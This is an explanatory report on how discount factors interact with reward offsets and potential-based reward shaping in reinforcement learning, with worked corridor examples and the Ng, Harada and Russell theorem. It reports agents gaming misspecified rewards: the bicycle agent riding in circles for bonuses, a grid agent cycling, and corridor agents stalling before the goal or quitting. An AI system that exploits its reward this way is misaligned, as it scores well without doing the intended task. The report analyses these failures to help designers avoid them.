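# How Discount Factors Interact with Reward Offsets and Potential-Based Reward Shaping

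## What are a discount factor, a reward offset and a shaping reward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The program is called the agent, and everything it acts on is called the environment. The designer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to what the agent does, and the agent's behaviour after training depends heavily on this function. Designers often adjust it, for example by adding the same number to the reward at every step or by adding a bonus for getting closer to the goal. Either adjustment can leave the agent's best behaviour unchanged or change it completely, and which of these happens often depends on another number, the discount factor.

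### States, policies and returns

The agent and the environment interact in separate steps. At each step the environment is in a state, which is a full description of the situation, such as the position on a chessboard or the angles and speeds of a robot's joints. The agent picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a single number that may be negative. Under the usual mathematical model of this loop, the Markov decision process, the current state holds everything from the past that matters for the future. A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the action to take or the probability of taking each action.

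Rewards arrive in a stream, and comparing two streams takes a single number for each. That number is the return. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines it as the sum of all rewards from now on, each multiplied by a power of the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1:

G₀ = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the step the agent is about to take, and it counts in full. With γ = 0.9, the next three rewards are multiplied by 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729. The same sum can be written more briefly as G₀ = r₀ + γG₁, where G₁ is the return from the next step onwards. This form makes it easy to compute returns backwards from the end of a task.

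The value of a state under a policy is the expected return of an agent that starts in that state and follows the policy. The expectation is over randomness in both the environment and the policy. An optimal policy has at least as high a value in every state as any other policy. There can be several optimal policies, because two actions can be equally good.

### Two readings of the discount factor

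Most simply, γ weights rewards by how long they are delayed. Murphy gives the example of an agent with γ = 0.99 that earns a single reward of 1 at the end of its task. The reward is worth 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86 if the agent takes 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17, so the agent does better by finishing sooner. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, connect this interpretation with economics, where (1−γ)/γ acts as an interest rate. For γ = 0.9, the rate is about 11% per step, and how steep that is depends on how long a step lasts.

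In the other reading, every reward counts in full however late it comes, but the process stops with probability 1−γ after each step. The agent is certain to get r₀. It gets r₁ only if the process continues after the first step, which has probability γ, and r₂ only if it also continues after the second, which has probability γ². The expected total is then r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, which is the discounted return again. Dewanto and Gallagher give an engine failure and somebody shutting down a robot as examples of such a stop.

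This second reading helps when choosing γ for a real machine, and it implies that long-lived equipment needs a γ extremely close to 1. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives the example of an industrial process that a controller samples once an hour and that has a 70% chance of lasting 20 years. Twenty years is 175,200 hours, so γ must satisfy γ¹⁷⁵²⁰⁰ = 0.7, which gives about 0.999998.

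The chance of stopping that γ describes is the same in every state and after every action, so the agent cannot make the stop come sooner or later. Dewanto and Gallagher warn that γ may describe random endings badly when they depend on states or actions. For example, γ alone does not capture the chance that a robot drives off a cliff.

In many tasks, neither reading is literally true, because the simulator won't shut off at random and a reward tomorrow is as good as a reward today. Designers still use a γ below 1, partly for mathematical reasons, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives two. If the rewards are bounded and γ is less than 1, the return is finite even when the task never ends. The standard method of computing values also becomes a contraction. Each pass re-estimates every state's value from those of its successors and multiplies the largest error by at most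 γ, so the estimates converge.

### The effective horizon

How far ahead does an agent with a given γ look? One answer comes from adding up the weights. Let S be the return from a reward of 1 on every step for ever:

S = 1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + …

Multiplying both sides by γ gives γS = γ + γ² + γ³ + …, which is the same series without its first term. So γS = S − 1, which gives S = 1/(1−γ). This is the effective horizon. If the process stops with probability 1−γ after each step, S is also the expected number of steps before it stops, because a step that happens with probability γᵏ adds γᵏ to the expected count.

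| γ | Chance of stopping after each step | Effective horizon 1/(1−γ) | Steps until the weight halves | Weight on a reward 100 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% | 10 | about 7 | 0.00003 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 100 | about 69 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 1,000 | about 693 | 0.90 |

The three discount factors are close in value but give very different horizons, because each extra nine multiplies the horizon by ten. The horizon is measured in steps, so its length in real time depends on how long a step lasts. In Murphy's example, a step lasts a tenth of a second and γ = 0.95, so the horizon of 20 steps is two seconds.

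Rewards beyond the effective horizon still count, and a large enough reward far beyond it can determine what the agent does. The share of the total weight beyond the first n steps is γⁿ. For all three values in the table, a little over a third of the weight lies beyond the horizon, and the share drops below 1% only at about five times the horizon.

### Tasks that end and tasks that do not

An episodic task, such as a game of chess or a run through a maze, can reach a terminal state, after which the agent receives no more reward. A new episode may then begin, but its rewards do not count towards the old one. A continuing task, such as keeping a chemical plant at the right temperature, never ends. If a task is certain to end within a fixed number of steps, γ can safely be 1, since the return is a sum of finitely many terms. In a continuing task with γ = 1, a reward of 1 on every step and a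 reward of 2 on every step would both add up to infinity, so the two could not be distinguished by their returns.

Interpreting discounting as a chance of stopping at each step slightly blurs the division between episodic and continuing tasks. *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) classes the discounted problem as a finite one of random length, and calls it a mistake to think of its horizon as infinite. Both descriptions give the same sum. In this report, a task is episodic if it has terminal states of its own, which the agent's actions can reach or avoid, and continuing if it does not.

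The same formulas cover episodic and continuing tasks if we replace the terminal state with an ordinary state that leads only to itself and gives a reward of 0 on every step. This makes an episodic task a continuing one without changing its returns. For example, a three-step episode with rewards r₀, r₁ and r₂ has return r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂, and the new state adds only zeros to that sum. The new state's value must satisfy V = 0 + γV, and for γ below 1 the only solution is V = 0, the same value as the terminal state it replaces.

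*Unifying task specification in reinforcement learning* (2016) illustrates the loop with a short chain of states in which the agent receives a reward of −1 per step until it leaves from the far end. It also offers an alternative that needs no extra state. The discount factor can vary between moves, and setting it to 0 on the final move removes all later rewards, which gives the same result as the loop.

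The equivalence holds only if the loop's reward is zero. If 1 were added to the reward of every step, including those in the loop, the dead end would have a value of 1/(1−γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9. In a real episodic task, nothing is added after termination because there are no more steps. *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems* (De Asis, Elsayed and He, 2026) bases its method on this view of termination.

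An episode is truncated, rather than terminated, when a time limit set by the experimenter ends it, for example after 1,000 steps, although the task could continue. The value of the last state still includes the rewards that would have followed.

### A corridor with three choices

A small invented example will serve from here on. Its arithmetic follows from the definitions above and comes from no published experiment.

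An agent stands in a corridor, 5 steps from a goal. At each time step it can advance one step, wait, or quit. Entering the goal gives a reward of 10, and every other move gives 0. The episode ends when the agent enters the goal or quits. The environment is deterministic, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

An agent that always advances enters the goal on its fifth step. Four steps come before that one, so the reward of 10 is multiplied by 0.9⁴, and the return is 10 × 0.9⁴ = 6.561. If we treat discounting as a chance of stopping at each step, the agent has a 65.61% chance of reaching the fifth step. An agent that always waits gets 0 at every step, and one that quits gets 0 immediately, so both have a return of 0.

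Waiting for a single step and then advancing is a different plan from waiting for ever, and it is worth more than 0. Working backwards from the goal gives the value of each choice in each position, provided that the agent behaves optimally afterwards:

| Steps from the goal | Advance | Wait once, then advance | Quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | 8.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 8.1 | 7.29 | 0 |
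| 4 | 7.29 | 6.561 | 0 |
| 5 | 6.561 | 5.905 | 0 |

Advancing is best everywhere. A wasted step costs a tenth of whatever the position was worth, and quitting costs all of it.

For γ strictly between 0 and 1, the discount factor changes these values a lot but doesn't change their order. The start of the corridor is worth 9.606 at γ = 0.99 and only 0.625 at γ = 0.5, but advancing is the only best choice in both cases and for every γ in between 0 and 1. At γ = 1, delay doesn't reduce the value, so every plan that eventually reaches the goal is worth 10, however long it takes. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, so all three choices tie at 0 in the first four positions, which are more than one step from the goal.

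If quitting gave a reward of 1 instead of 0, the best policy would depend on γ. At the start of the corridor, walking to the goal has a discounted return of 10γ⁴, which exceeds 1 only if γ is above about 0.56. At γ = 0.9 the agent should still walk to the goal, but at γ = 0.5 it should quit. So a change to the rewards that leaves the best policy the same at one discount factor can alter it at another.

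### Two changes to the reward

A reward offset is a constant c that a designer adds to the reward of every step, including the last. With c = −1 in the corridor, each of the first four advances gives a reward of −1, entering the goal gives 9 and quitting gives −1. In continuing tasks, an offset raises or lowers the return of every policy equally, so the best policy stays the same. When episodes can end, an offset may change the best policy because the agent's choices affect how many times it receives c.

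A shaping reward is an extra reward that a designer adds to the task's own reward to help the agent learn faster. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, names sparse and delayed rewards as central obstacles that shaping addresses, and the corridor has both. An agent that starts by choosing among its three actions at random reaches the goal only if it advances five times before it quits, which happens in one episode out of 32 on average. In the other 31, it receives only zero rewards and has nothing to learn from. A small bonus for each step forward would let it start learning much sooner, but it might learn to pursue the bonuses instead of the goal.

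Potential-based shaping avoids that risk. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to each state s, usually as a guess at how good the state is. When the agent moves from state s to state s', it receives an additional reward of γΦ(s') − Φ(s). Under the right conditions, this provably leaves the optimal policies unchanged. One question is whether the γ in this formula has to be the same γ that the agent uses for its return.

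A change to the reward is policy-invariant if it leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. In the corridor, this means that "advance" must still be the best choice in all five positions. Which offsets and shaping rewards meet this condition, and how does the answer depend on γ?

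## Why does potential-based shaping leave the best policy unchanged?

Potential-based shaping was a response to reward bonuses that had led agents to learn unintended behavior. In the standard example, *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) trained an agent to keep a bicycle upright and then also to ride it to a goal.

*Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"; Randløv, 1998) describes the balancing half of the work, which was already hard. At each step, the agent received the lean of a simulated bicycle, the angle of its handlebars, and how fast both were changing. It then chose how hard to turn the handlebars and whether to shift its weight. Its only feedback was a penalty when the bicycle fell over. On average, the bicycle fell about 500 times before the agent could keep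 it up for 1,000 seconds.

An agent at that stage is very unlikely to reach a distant goal by accident, so Randløv and Alstrøm added a reward for riding towards it. In their account, quoted in Klassen's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), they rewarded the agent for approaching the goal "but did not punish it for driving away from it". The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. On each circle, it earned rewards while heading towards the goal and lost nothing while heading away, so circling scored well under its reward function.

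Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, reproduced the fault in a much simpler setting. Their agent started in one corner of a 20-by-20 grid, and the task rewarded it only for reaching the opposite corner. They added a bonus of 1 for every move right or down, since both directions lead to the goal. Across 50 independent runs of 100 episodes each, the agent's performance got worse with training because it learned to collect the bonus by moving in a cycle instead of heading for the goal.

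The discount factor affects whether such a cycle is worth more than finishing the task. Suppose the agent in the corridor can also step back, and the designer adds 1 for every advance and nothing for a step back. At γ = 0.9, walking to the goal has a return of 10.66. The most the agent can get without ever finishing is 6.55, by walking up to the goal and then going back and forth in front of it, so it should still finish. At γ = 0.99, finishing is worth 14.5 and going back and forth is worth 51.7, so with the same bonus the agent does better by never finishing.

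### Taking back what the agent earned

The remedy is to subtract as much reward when the agent moves away from the goal as is added when it moves closer. Klassen illustrates this without discounting, on a row of four states that leads to a goal. Every step gives a reward of −1, except that moving from the last state to the goal gives 100. With a bonus of 3 for each step in the right direction, a step forward gives 2 and a step back gives −1. A round trip of one step forward and one step back then gives 1, and the agent can repeat it without limit. If 3 is also subtracted for each step back, the round trip gives 2 − 4 = −2, the same as with no bonus.

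Klassen gets this effect by assigning the four states potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 and adding the difference in potential to the reward of each step. The differences cancel over any route that brings the agent back to the same state, because it returns to the same potential. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the general condition for the undiscounted case, which is that the shaping rewards must add up to zero around every cycle.

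With discounting, the plain differences Φ(s') − Φ(s) no longer cancel around the cycle, because the agent gives less weight to later steps. The γ in γΦ(s') − Φ(s) corrects for this.

### The theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved the result in general. Let F(s, a, s') be a shaping reward that a designer adds when the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in state s'. F is potential-based if there is a potential Φ such that

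F(s, a, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

for every s, a and s'. The γ here is the discount factor of the task. The theorem has two halves, which *Robusta* (2021), a paper on automated feature selection, restates in full:

- **Sufficiency.** If F is potential-based, every policy that is optimal with the shaping reward is also optimal without it. The converse holds too, so the two sets of optimal policies are the same.
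- **Necessity.** If F is not potential-based, there are transition probabilities and a task reward for which no policy that is optimal with the shaping reward is optimal without it.

If γ is below 1 and the number of states is finite, the theorem needs no further conditions. For γ = 1, Klassen lists two further conditions. The task must have an absorbing state, such as the zero-reward loop that can replace a terminal state, and every policy must eventually reach it with probability 1 from every starting state. The formula for F then has to hold only outside the absorbing state. The corridor fails the second condition because an agent that always waits never finishes, so the theorem covers the corridor for every γ below 1 but not for γ = 1.

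### Why the shaping rewards cancel

Consider an agent that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. The agent discounts the shaping reward of each step like any other reward, which gives three contributions to its return:

Step 0: γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)

Step 1: γ × [γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] = γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)

Step 2: γ² × [γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

In the sum, γΦ(s₁) from step 0 cancels −γΦ(s₁) from step 1, and γ²Φ(s₂) from step 1 cancels −γ²Φ(s₂) from step 2. Only γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀) remains. The same happens for any number of steps n:

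Total shaping = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If Φ is bounded and γ is below 1, the first term goes to zero as n grows. For example, if |Φ| never exceeds 10 and γ = 0.9, the term's size is below 0.0003 after 100 steps. Over an endless path, the shaping rewards therefore add up to exactly −Φ(s₀). The agent can't change this total, because it doesn't choose where it starts. Every policy's return from s₀ shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. This is true even if the environment is random, because the total is the same on every path from s₀.

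The cancellation requires the designer and the agent to use the same discount factor. In step 0, the γ in γΦ(s₁) comes from the designer's formula. In step 1, it comes from the agent, which discounts everything that happens one step later. If the designer had used a different number γ', the two terms would leave a remainder of (γ' − γ)Φ(s₁), and similar remainders would follow for s₂, s₃ and every later state. The agent's actions influence which states those are, so the remainders can change which policy is best.

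When an episode ends after n steps, the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) seems to remain, but it is 0 if the terminal state has a potential of 0.

Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, compare the result to a conservative force in physics, such as gravity. The energy it takes to carry a stone up a hill depends on the heights of the two end points, not on the path between them. Designers of new systems still rely on the cancellation argument. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025), which describes a reward model for robots that manipulate objects, repeats it line by line to justify its own shaping reward.

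### How the value of each action changes

The argument so far compares whole policies from a single starting state. Another proof, which Klassen's slides follow, gives the effect on every action in every state. Let Q*(s, a) be the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and behaves optimally afterwards. The corridor table in the previous section consists of these Q-values. They satisfy the Bellman equation, which splits the return into the next reward and everything after it:

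Q*(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s') + γ max Q*(s', a')]

Here E is the expectation over the next state s', R is the task's reward, and the maximum is over the actions a' available in s'. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides gives

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R(s, a, s') − Φ(s) + γ max Q*(s', a')]

The next step brings Φ(s') into the equation. Taking Φ(s') off every Q-value in s' lowers their maximum by Φ(s'), so adding it back keeps the total the same:

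γ max Q*(s', a') = γΦ(s') + γ max [Q*(s', a') − Φ(s')]

This is the line at which the shaping γ must equal the agent's γ. The γ in front of Φ(s') is the one with which the agent discounts the value of the next state. Substituting the line into the equation above gives

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s', a') − Φ(s'))]

The terms γΦ(s') − Φ(s) are the shaping reward, but only if the designer used the agent's γ. The equation is then the Bellman equation of the shaped task, with Q* − Φ in place of the Q-values. For γ below 1 and bounded rewards, a Bellman equation has only one bounded solution, for the same reason that repeated passes over the values converge. So the optimal Q-values of the shaped task, written Q*', are

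Q*'(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − Φ(s)

All the actions in a state shift by the same amount, and whichever was best before is best now.

In the corridor, a natural potential is minus the number of steps left to the goal, with 0 once the episode has ended. It runs from −5 at the start to −1 just before the goal. Subtracting a negative potential raises the Q-values, so with γ = 0.9 they become:

| Steps from the goal | Potential Φ | Advance | Wait once, then advance | Quit |
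|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | −2 | 11 | 10.1 | 2 |
| 3 | −3 | 11.1 | 10.29 | 3 |
| 4 | −4 | 11.29 | 10.561 | 4 |
| 5 | −5 | 11.561 | 10.905 | 5 |

In each row, all three numbers are higher than before by the number of steps left, so the gaps between them haven't changed. At the start, advancing is still worth 0.656 more than waiting and 6.561 more than quitting.

Klassen points out that the same shift holds for any policy, optimal or not. A policy that falls 0.1 short of the optimum in the shaped task also falls 0.1 short in the original one. This matters because training usually stops at a policy that is good but not optimal.

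The formula also suggests using the optimal values as the potential. If Φ(s) equals the optimal value of every state, the optimal values of the shaped task are all 0. In the corridor, every advance would then earn a reward of 0 and every wait an immediate penalty, so the agent could find the best action from the next reward alone. A designer who knew the optimal values would not need learning, but a rough estimate can help. For a grid in which a move succeeds 80% of the time and each step costs 1, Klassen's slides estimate a state's value as minus its distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

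### Potentials that depend on more than the state

The proof also works when the potential changes over time, as long as the shaping reward uses the new potential for s' and the old one for s. The terms still cancel in pairs, and the total is minus the starting state's initial potential.

If the potential also depends on the action, the cancellation leaves −Φ(s, a), which differs between actions in the same state. The agent must therefore add Φ(s, a) back to its Q-values when it chooses an action, as *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) explains.

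Harutyunyan and colleagues combined both extensions to convert an arbitrary bonus into a potential that the agent learns during training. On their grid, the plain bonus for moving right or down had trapped the agent, but the converted version sped up learning considerably. However, *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* reports that Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2022 that the conversion can alter the optimal policy, contrary to what Harutyunyan and colleagues believed. This does not affect the original theorem, which uses a fixed potential on states.

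### Why going round in circles gains nothing

Under potential-based shaping, an agent can still earn shaping rewards by going round in circles, which sounds like the bicycle problem. If the agent returns to its starting state s₀ after n steps, the discounted shaping rewards along the way add up to (γⁿ − 1)Φ(s₀), which is positive when the potential is negative.

From a given starting point, the agent earns the same total discounted shaping reward however it behaves, so shaping gives it no reason to prefer one policy over another. The table below gives the shaping rewards for four ways of behaving from the start of the corridor, with the same potential as above and γ = 0.9. It excludes the task's own reward.

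| Behaviour | Shaping rewards, in order | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|
| Advance to the goal | 1.4, 1.3, 1.2, 1.1, 1 | 5 |
| Wait for ever | 0.5 on every step | 5 |
| Step forward and back for ever | 1.4, −0.5, 1.4, −0.5, … | 5 |
| Quit at once | 5 | 5 |

Each round trip of one step forward and one step back earns a discounted shaping reward of 1.4 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95. Repeated forever, these trips earn a discounted total of 5, which equals −Φ(s₀), the same as for the other three. All four therefore differ only in the task's own reward, which adds 6.561 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise.

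The table also shows that the shaping reward for a single step can be misleading. Quitting earns the largest immediate shaping reward, even though it ties with never finishing as the worst choice. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) gives a similar example from a navigation task in which stepping into lava ends the episode. Halfway to the goal, stepping into lava earns a shaping reward of 0.5, while the best step forward earns about 0.12. Yet the discounted total of the shaping rewards is the same whether the episode ends in lava or at the goal.

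The same paper calculates how much extra reward an agent could collect if only increases in potential counted, which is essentially how Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded their bicycle-riding agent. An agent that moves back and forth between two neighbouring cells, turning round each time, takes six actions per round. At γ = 0.99, repeating this forever is worth up to about 2.0. An agent that goes straight to its goal doesn't get this extra reward, so circling is a real gain under this scheme.

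### What the necessity half claims

The second half of the theorem still allows some other bonuses to leave the best policy unchanged in some tasks. Ng and colleagues write that other changes "may yield suboptimal policies unless further assumptions are made" about the task.

Suppose an agent at a fork can go left or right, and both paths reach the same end state in two steps. A designer adds a bonus of 1 for going left and nothing for going right. No potential can produce this bonus, because potential-based shaping adds the same discounted total to both paths, γ²Φ(end) − Φ(fork), and so can't change which path is better.

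Now suppose the task itself gives 0.5 for going right and 0 for going left. Without the bonus, the agent should go right. With the bonus, going left is worth 1 and going right is still worth 0.5, so the agent should go left. But if the task gives 3 for going right, the agent should go right with or without the bonus.

The general argument is similar. Jenner and colleagues prove that, for γ below 1, a bounded shaping reward is potential-based if its discounted total is the same along every endless path from the same state. (A path that ends counts as endless here because the terminal state loops back to itself.) So if a shaping reward is not potential-based, there must be two paths from one state whose totals differ by some d > 0. We can construct a task in which the agent chooses between these paths and earns a task reward of d/2 for taking the one with the smaller shaping total. That path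 is better by d/2 in the original task, but shaping makes it worse by d/2.

So potential-based shaping is necessary only when the designer must guarantee an unchanged best policy without knowing the task. With more knowledge, other changes can be safe too. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises all the reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task, and potential-based shaping covers only some of them.

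Harutyunyan and colleagues trained an agent to balance a pole on a moving cart and added a bonus for moving the cart in the direction the pole was leaning. The bonus was not potential-based, but it did much less damage than the one on the grid, because collecting it in a cycle keeps the pole up, which is the task. Even so, it changed the set of optimal policies. An agent that holds the pole perfectly upright does the original task as well as possible but never earns the bonus, so the bonus makes it suboptimal.

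### What if the designer knows part of the task?

The 1999 necessity proof allows any environment, including one in which the agent can jump from any state to any other. Designers can usually rule out some environments. Someone who trains an agent in a grid, for example, may not know where the walls are but does know that the agent cannot teleport between opposite corners. A wider range of bonuses might be safe if they only had to be safe in plausible environments.

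Jenner and colleagues show that this kind of knowledge often doesn't help. They represent it as a list of transitions that might be possible, and call a shaping reward optimality-preserving if it leaves the optimal policies unchanged for every task reward and every environment that uses only transitions from the list. Their result requires a condition they call distinguishing actions. If the list allows the agent to move from a state to either of two next states, it must also allow the agent to reach them by different actions. Under this condition, with γ below 1 and bounded rewards, potential-based shaping with a bounded potential is still the only optimality-preserving kind. Their paper leaves open whether an even weaker condition would be enough.

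We can also check a shaping reward locally by comparing its discounted totals along pairs of two-step paths with the same start and end. Potential-based shaping always gives equal totals. Conversely, if the totals are equal for every such pair, the shaping is potential-based, provided that any two moves from the same state can be followed by moves that bring the agent to a common state. A grid in which the agent can undo every move meets this condition, since the agent can return to the original state after either move.

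The plain bonus of 1 for each advance in the corridor fails the check. From a position in the middle, an agent that steps forward and then back earns 1, while an agent that steps back and then forward earns 0.9, even though both end where they started.

A mismatched discount factor also makes the total shaping reward depend on the path. If the designer uses γ' and the agent uses γ, the discounted total over two steps through a middle state m contains the term (γ' − γ)Φ(m), while the other terms depend only on the start and end states. Two paths with the same start and end therefore have different totals if their middle states have different potentials. By the necessity half of the theorem, this changes the best policy in some task. In any particular task, the mismatch may still be harmless if the leftover terms are too small to outweigh differences in the task's own reward.

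## What goes wrong when the shaping reward uses a different discount factor?

The guarantee of potential-based shaping holds only if the discount factor in the shaping formula, γ', equals the agent's discount factor, γ. The shaping reward is often defined in the environment while γ is set in the training algorithm, so someone who tunes γ may forget to update γ'. Other designers leave the discount factor out of the formula and add Φ(s') − Φ(s), which is equivalent to setting γ' = 1.

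### The residual

Adding and subtracting γΦ(s') splits a mismatched shaping reward into two parts:

γ'Φ(s') − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s') − Φ(s)] + (γ' − γ)Φ(s')

The bracketed term is matched shaping, which shifts every policy's return from a given start state by the same amount, so any change in the best policy must come from the residual, (γ' − γ)Φ(s'). The agent receives this residual on every step, in proportion to the potential of the state it enters. It is 0 on the last step of an episode because the terminal state has a potential of 0.

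Over an endless run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the discounted residuals add up to

(γ' − γ) × [Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …]

Since the weights sum to 1/(1−γ), multiplying the bracket by 1−γ gives a weighted average of the potentials along the run, in which earlier states count for more. If we call this discounted average Φ̄, then

Total residual = (γ' − γ)/(1 − γ) × Φ̄

The formula also covers episodes that end, with a potential of 0 for every step after the end. The factor in front of Φ̄ equals 1 − H/H', where H = 1/(1−γ) is the agent's effective horizon and H' = 1/(1−γ') is the horizon that the shaping formula assumes. So the ratio of the horizons determines the error, and two discount factors that look almost equal can have very different horizons:

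| Agent's γ | γ' = 0.9 | γ' = 0.99 | γ' = 0.999 | γ' = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 0.99 | −9 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 0.999 | −99 | −9 | 0 | 1 |

If γ' is higher than γ, the factor (γ' − γ)/(1 − γ) is at most 1, and it equals 1 for every γ below 1 when the shaping reward is a plain difference in potential (γ' = 1). If γ' is lower than γ, the factor is negative and its size has no such limit. Suppose a designer writes a shaping reward for γ = 0.99 and a colleague later raises the agent's γ to 0.999. The two discount factors differ by only 0.009, but the total residual is now −9 times the average potential.

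If we treat discounting as a chance of stopping after each step, the plain differences in potential up to the stop add up to the potential of the state the agent has reached minus the potential of the state where it began. Their expected total is Φ̄ − Φ(s₀), where Φ̄ is the expected potential at the moment of stopping. The agent therefore gains by being in a high-potential state when the process stops, even if it never finishes the task from there.

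### An agent that waits in front of the goal

Suppose the designer of the corridor assigns the potential 14 − 2d to the position d steps from the goal. The potential rises from 4 at the start to 12 just before the goal, and it is 0 once the episode has ended. As before, the goal is worth 10 and γ = 0.9. The designer adds plain differences, so γ' = 1. An agent one step from the goal then has these returns:

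| Choice one step from the goal | Task reward alone | With matched shaping | With plain differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the goal | 10 | −2 | −2 |
| Wait for ever | 0 | −12 | 0 |
| Quit | 0 | −12 | −12 |

Entering the goal takes the potential from 12 to 0, so the agent gets 10 − 12 = −2 under either kind of shaping. Waiting leaves the potential at 12, so the plain difference is 0. Since 0 is more than −2, the agent waits forever. With matched shaping, each wait would give 0.9 × 12 − 12 = −1.2. Waiting forever would then give a discounted total of −12, which is 10 less than entering the goal gives. The residual of 0.1 × 12 = 1.2 per wait exactly cancels that penalty.

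With shaping, an agent at the start does best by advancing four times and then stopping in front of the goal. Each advance earns a shaping reward of 2, for a discounted total of 6.878. Continuing into the goal would reduce this to 5.566. Under the task's own reward, finishing is better, with a discounted return of 6.561 compared with 0 for stopping short. A designer who monitored only the shaped return would therefore see a higher number for the agent that never completes the task.

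The same comparison gives a general condition. Let R be the reward for entering the goal and Φ the potential of the state just before it. Entering gives R − Φ. Waiting for ever gives (γ' − 1)Φ on every step, or (γ' − 1)Φ/(1 − γ) in total. Adding Φ to both returns and comparing them shows that waiting is better when

Φ(γ' − γ)/(1 − γ) > R

For Φ = 12, R = 10 and γ = 0.9, this happens when γ' exceeds about 0.983. A small mismatch is therefore safe here, but γ' = 0.99 is too high.

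For plain differences (γ' = 1), the condition reduces to Φ > R, which doesn't depend on γ. Raising the agent's γ towards 1 therefore doesn't remove the problem, even though it brings γ closer to γ'. At γ = 0.999, the residual for each wait falls from 1.2 to 0.012, but the agent's horizon grows from 10 steps to 1,000, so the total is still 12. Setting γ = 1 would make the two discount factors match, but it wouldn't help either, because the invariance theorem doesn't cover the corridor in that case.

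### An agent that gives up at the start

A γ' below γ can have the opposite effect. Suppose the agent's γ is 0.99, the shaping formula uses γ' = 0.9, and the designer multiplies the potential by four, so it rises from 16 at the start to 48 just before the goal. Each residual is −0.09 times the potential of the next state.

On the way to the goal, the agent enters states with potentials of 24, 32, 40 and 48, and then the terminal state. The discounted residuals add up to

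−0.09 × (24 + 0.99 × 32 + 0.99² × 40 + 0.99³ × 48) = −12.73

The goal is worth 10 × 0.99⁴ = 9.61 from the start. Matched shaping adds −16 to every plan, and walking to the goal also adds the residual of −12.73, for a return of 9.61 − 12.73 − 16 = −19.13. Quitting immediately has no residual and returns −16, so the agent should quit on its first move.

The problem can't be seen from the individual rewards. The first four advances earn shaping rewards of 5.6, 4.8, 4 and 3.2, which seem to encourage walking, and only the step into the goal has a large negative reward, 10 − 48 = −38. With matched shaping, that final step would have the same reward, but the four advances would earn enough more to make walking to the goal the better choice.

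The agent still finishes when it is three or fewer steps from the goal, because the residual on the remaining path is smaller than the value of the goal, but it quits from four or five steps away. The fault could therefore go unnoticed if training always began near the goal.

Quadrupling the potential also contributes to the failure. With the original potential, the residual from the start is −3.18, and the agent walks to the goal as it should. It begins to quit when the potential is a little over three times the original. Multiplying the potential by a constant never changes the best policy when the discount factors match, but it can when they differ.

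### Which way the mismatch pushes

The sign of the residual depends on both γ' − γ and Φ. In a task that can end, it has these effects:

| | Positive potentials | Negative potentials |
|---|---|---|
| γ' above γ | A bonus on each step that doesn't end the episode, which favours staying | A penalty on each such step, which favours ending |
| γ' below γ | A penalty on each such step, which favours ending | A bonus on each such step, which favours staying |

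The zero point of the potential therefore matters. In the waiting example, subtracting 14 from the potential of every corridor position gives −2d and leaves the plain differences between those positions unchanged. Entering the goal now raises the potential by 2 instead of lowering it by 12. The agent gets 12 for entering and 0 for waiting forever, so it no longer has a reason to stop short of the goal.

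Negative potentials can also cause trouble, because quitting raises the potential to 0. Suppose the potential is −d, where d is the number of steps left to the goal, and the shaping reward is the plain difference in potential. With γ = 0.9 and a start five steps from the goal, quitting immediately gives a return of 5. Walking to the goal gives a shaping reward of 1 per step, for a discounted total of 4.10, plus the discounted goal reward. Walking therefore returns 10.66 if the goal reward is 10, but only 4.75 if it is 1, which makes quitting the better plan. Matched shaping would add 5 to the return of both plans, so walking would be better even with a goal reward of 1.

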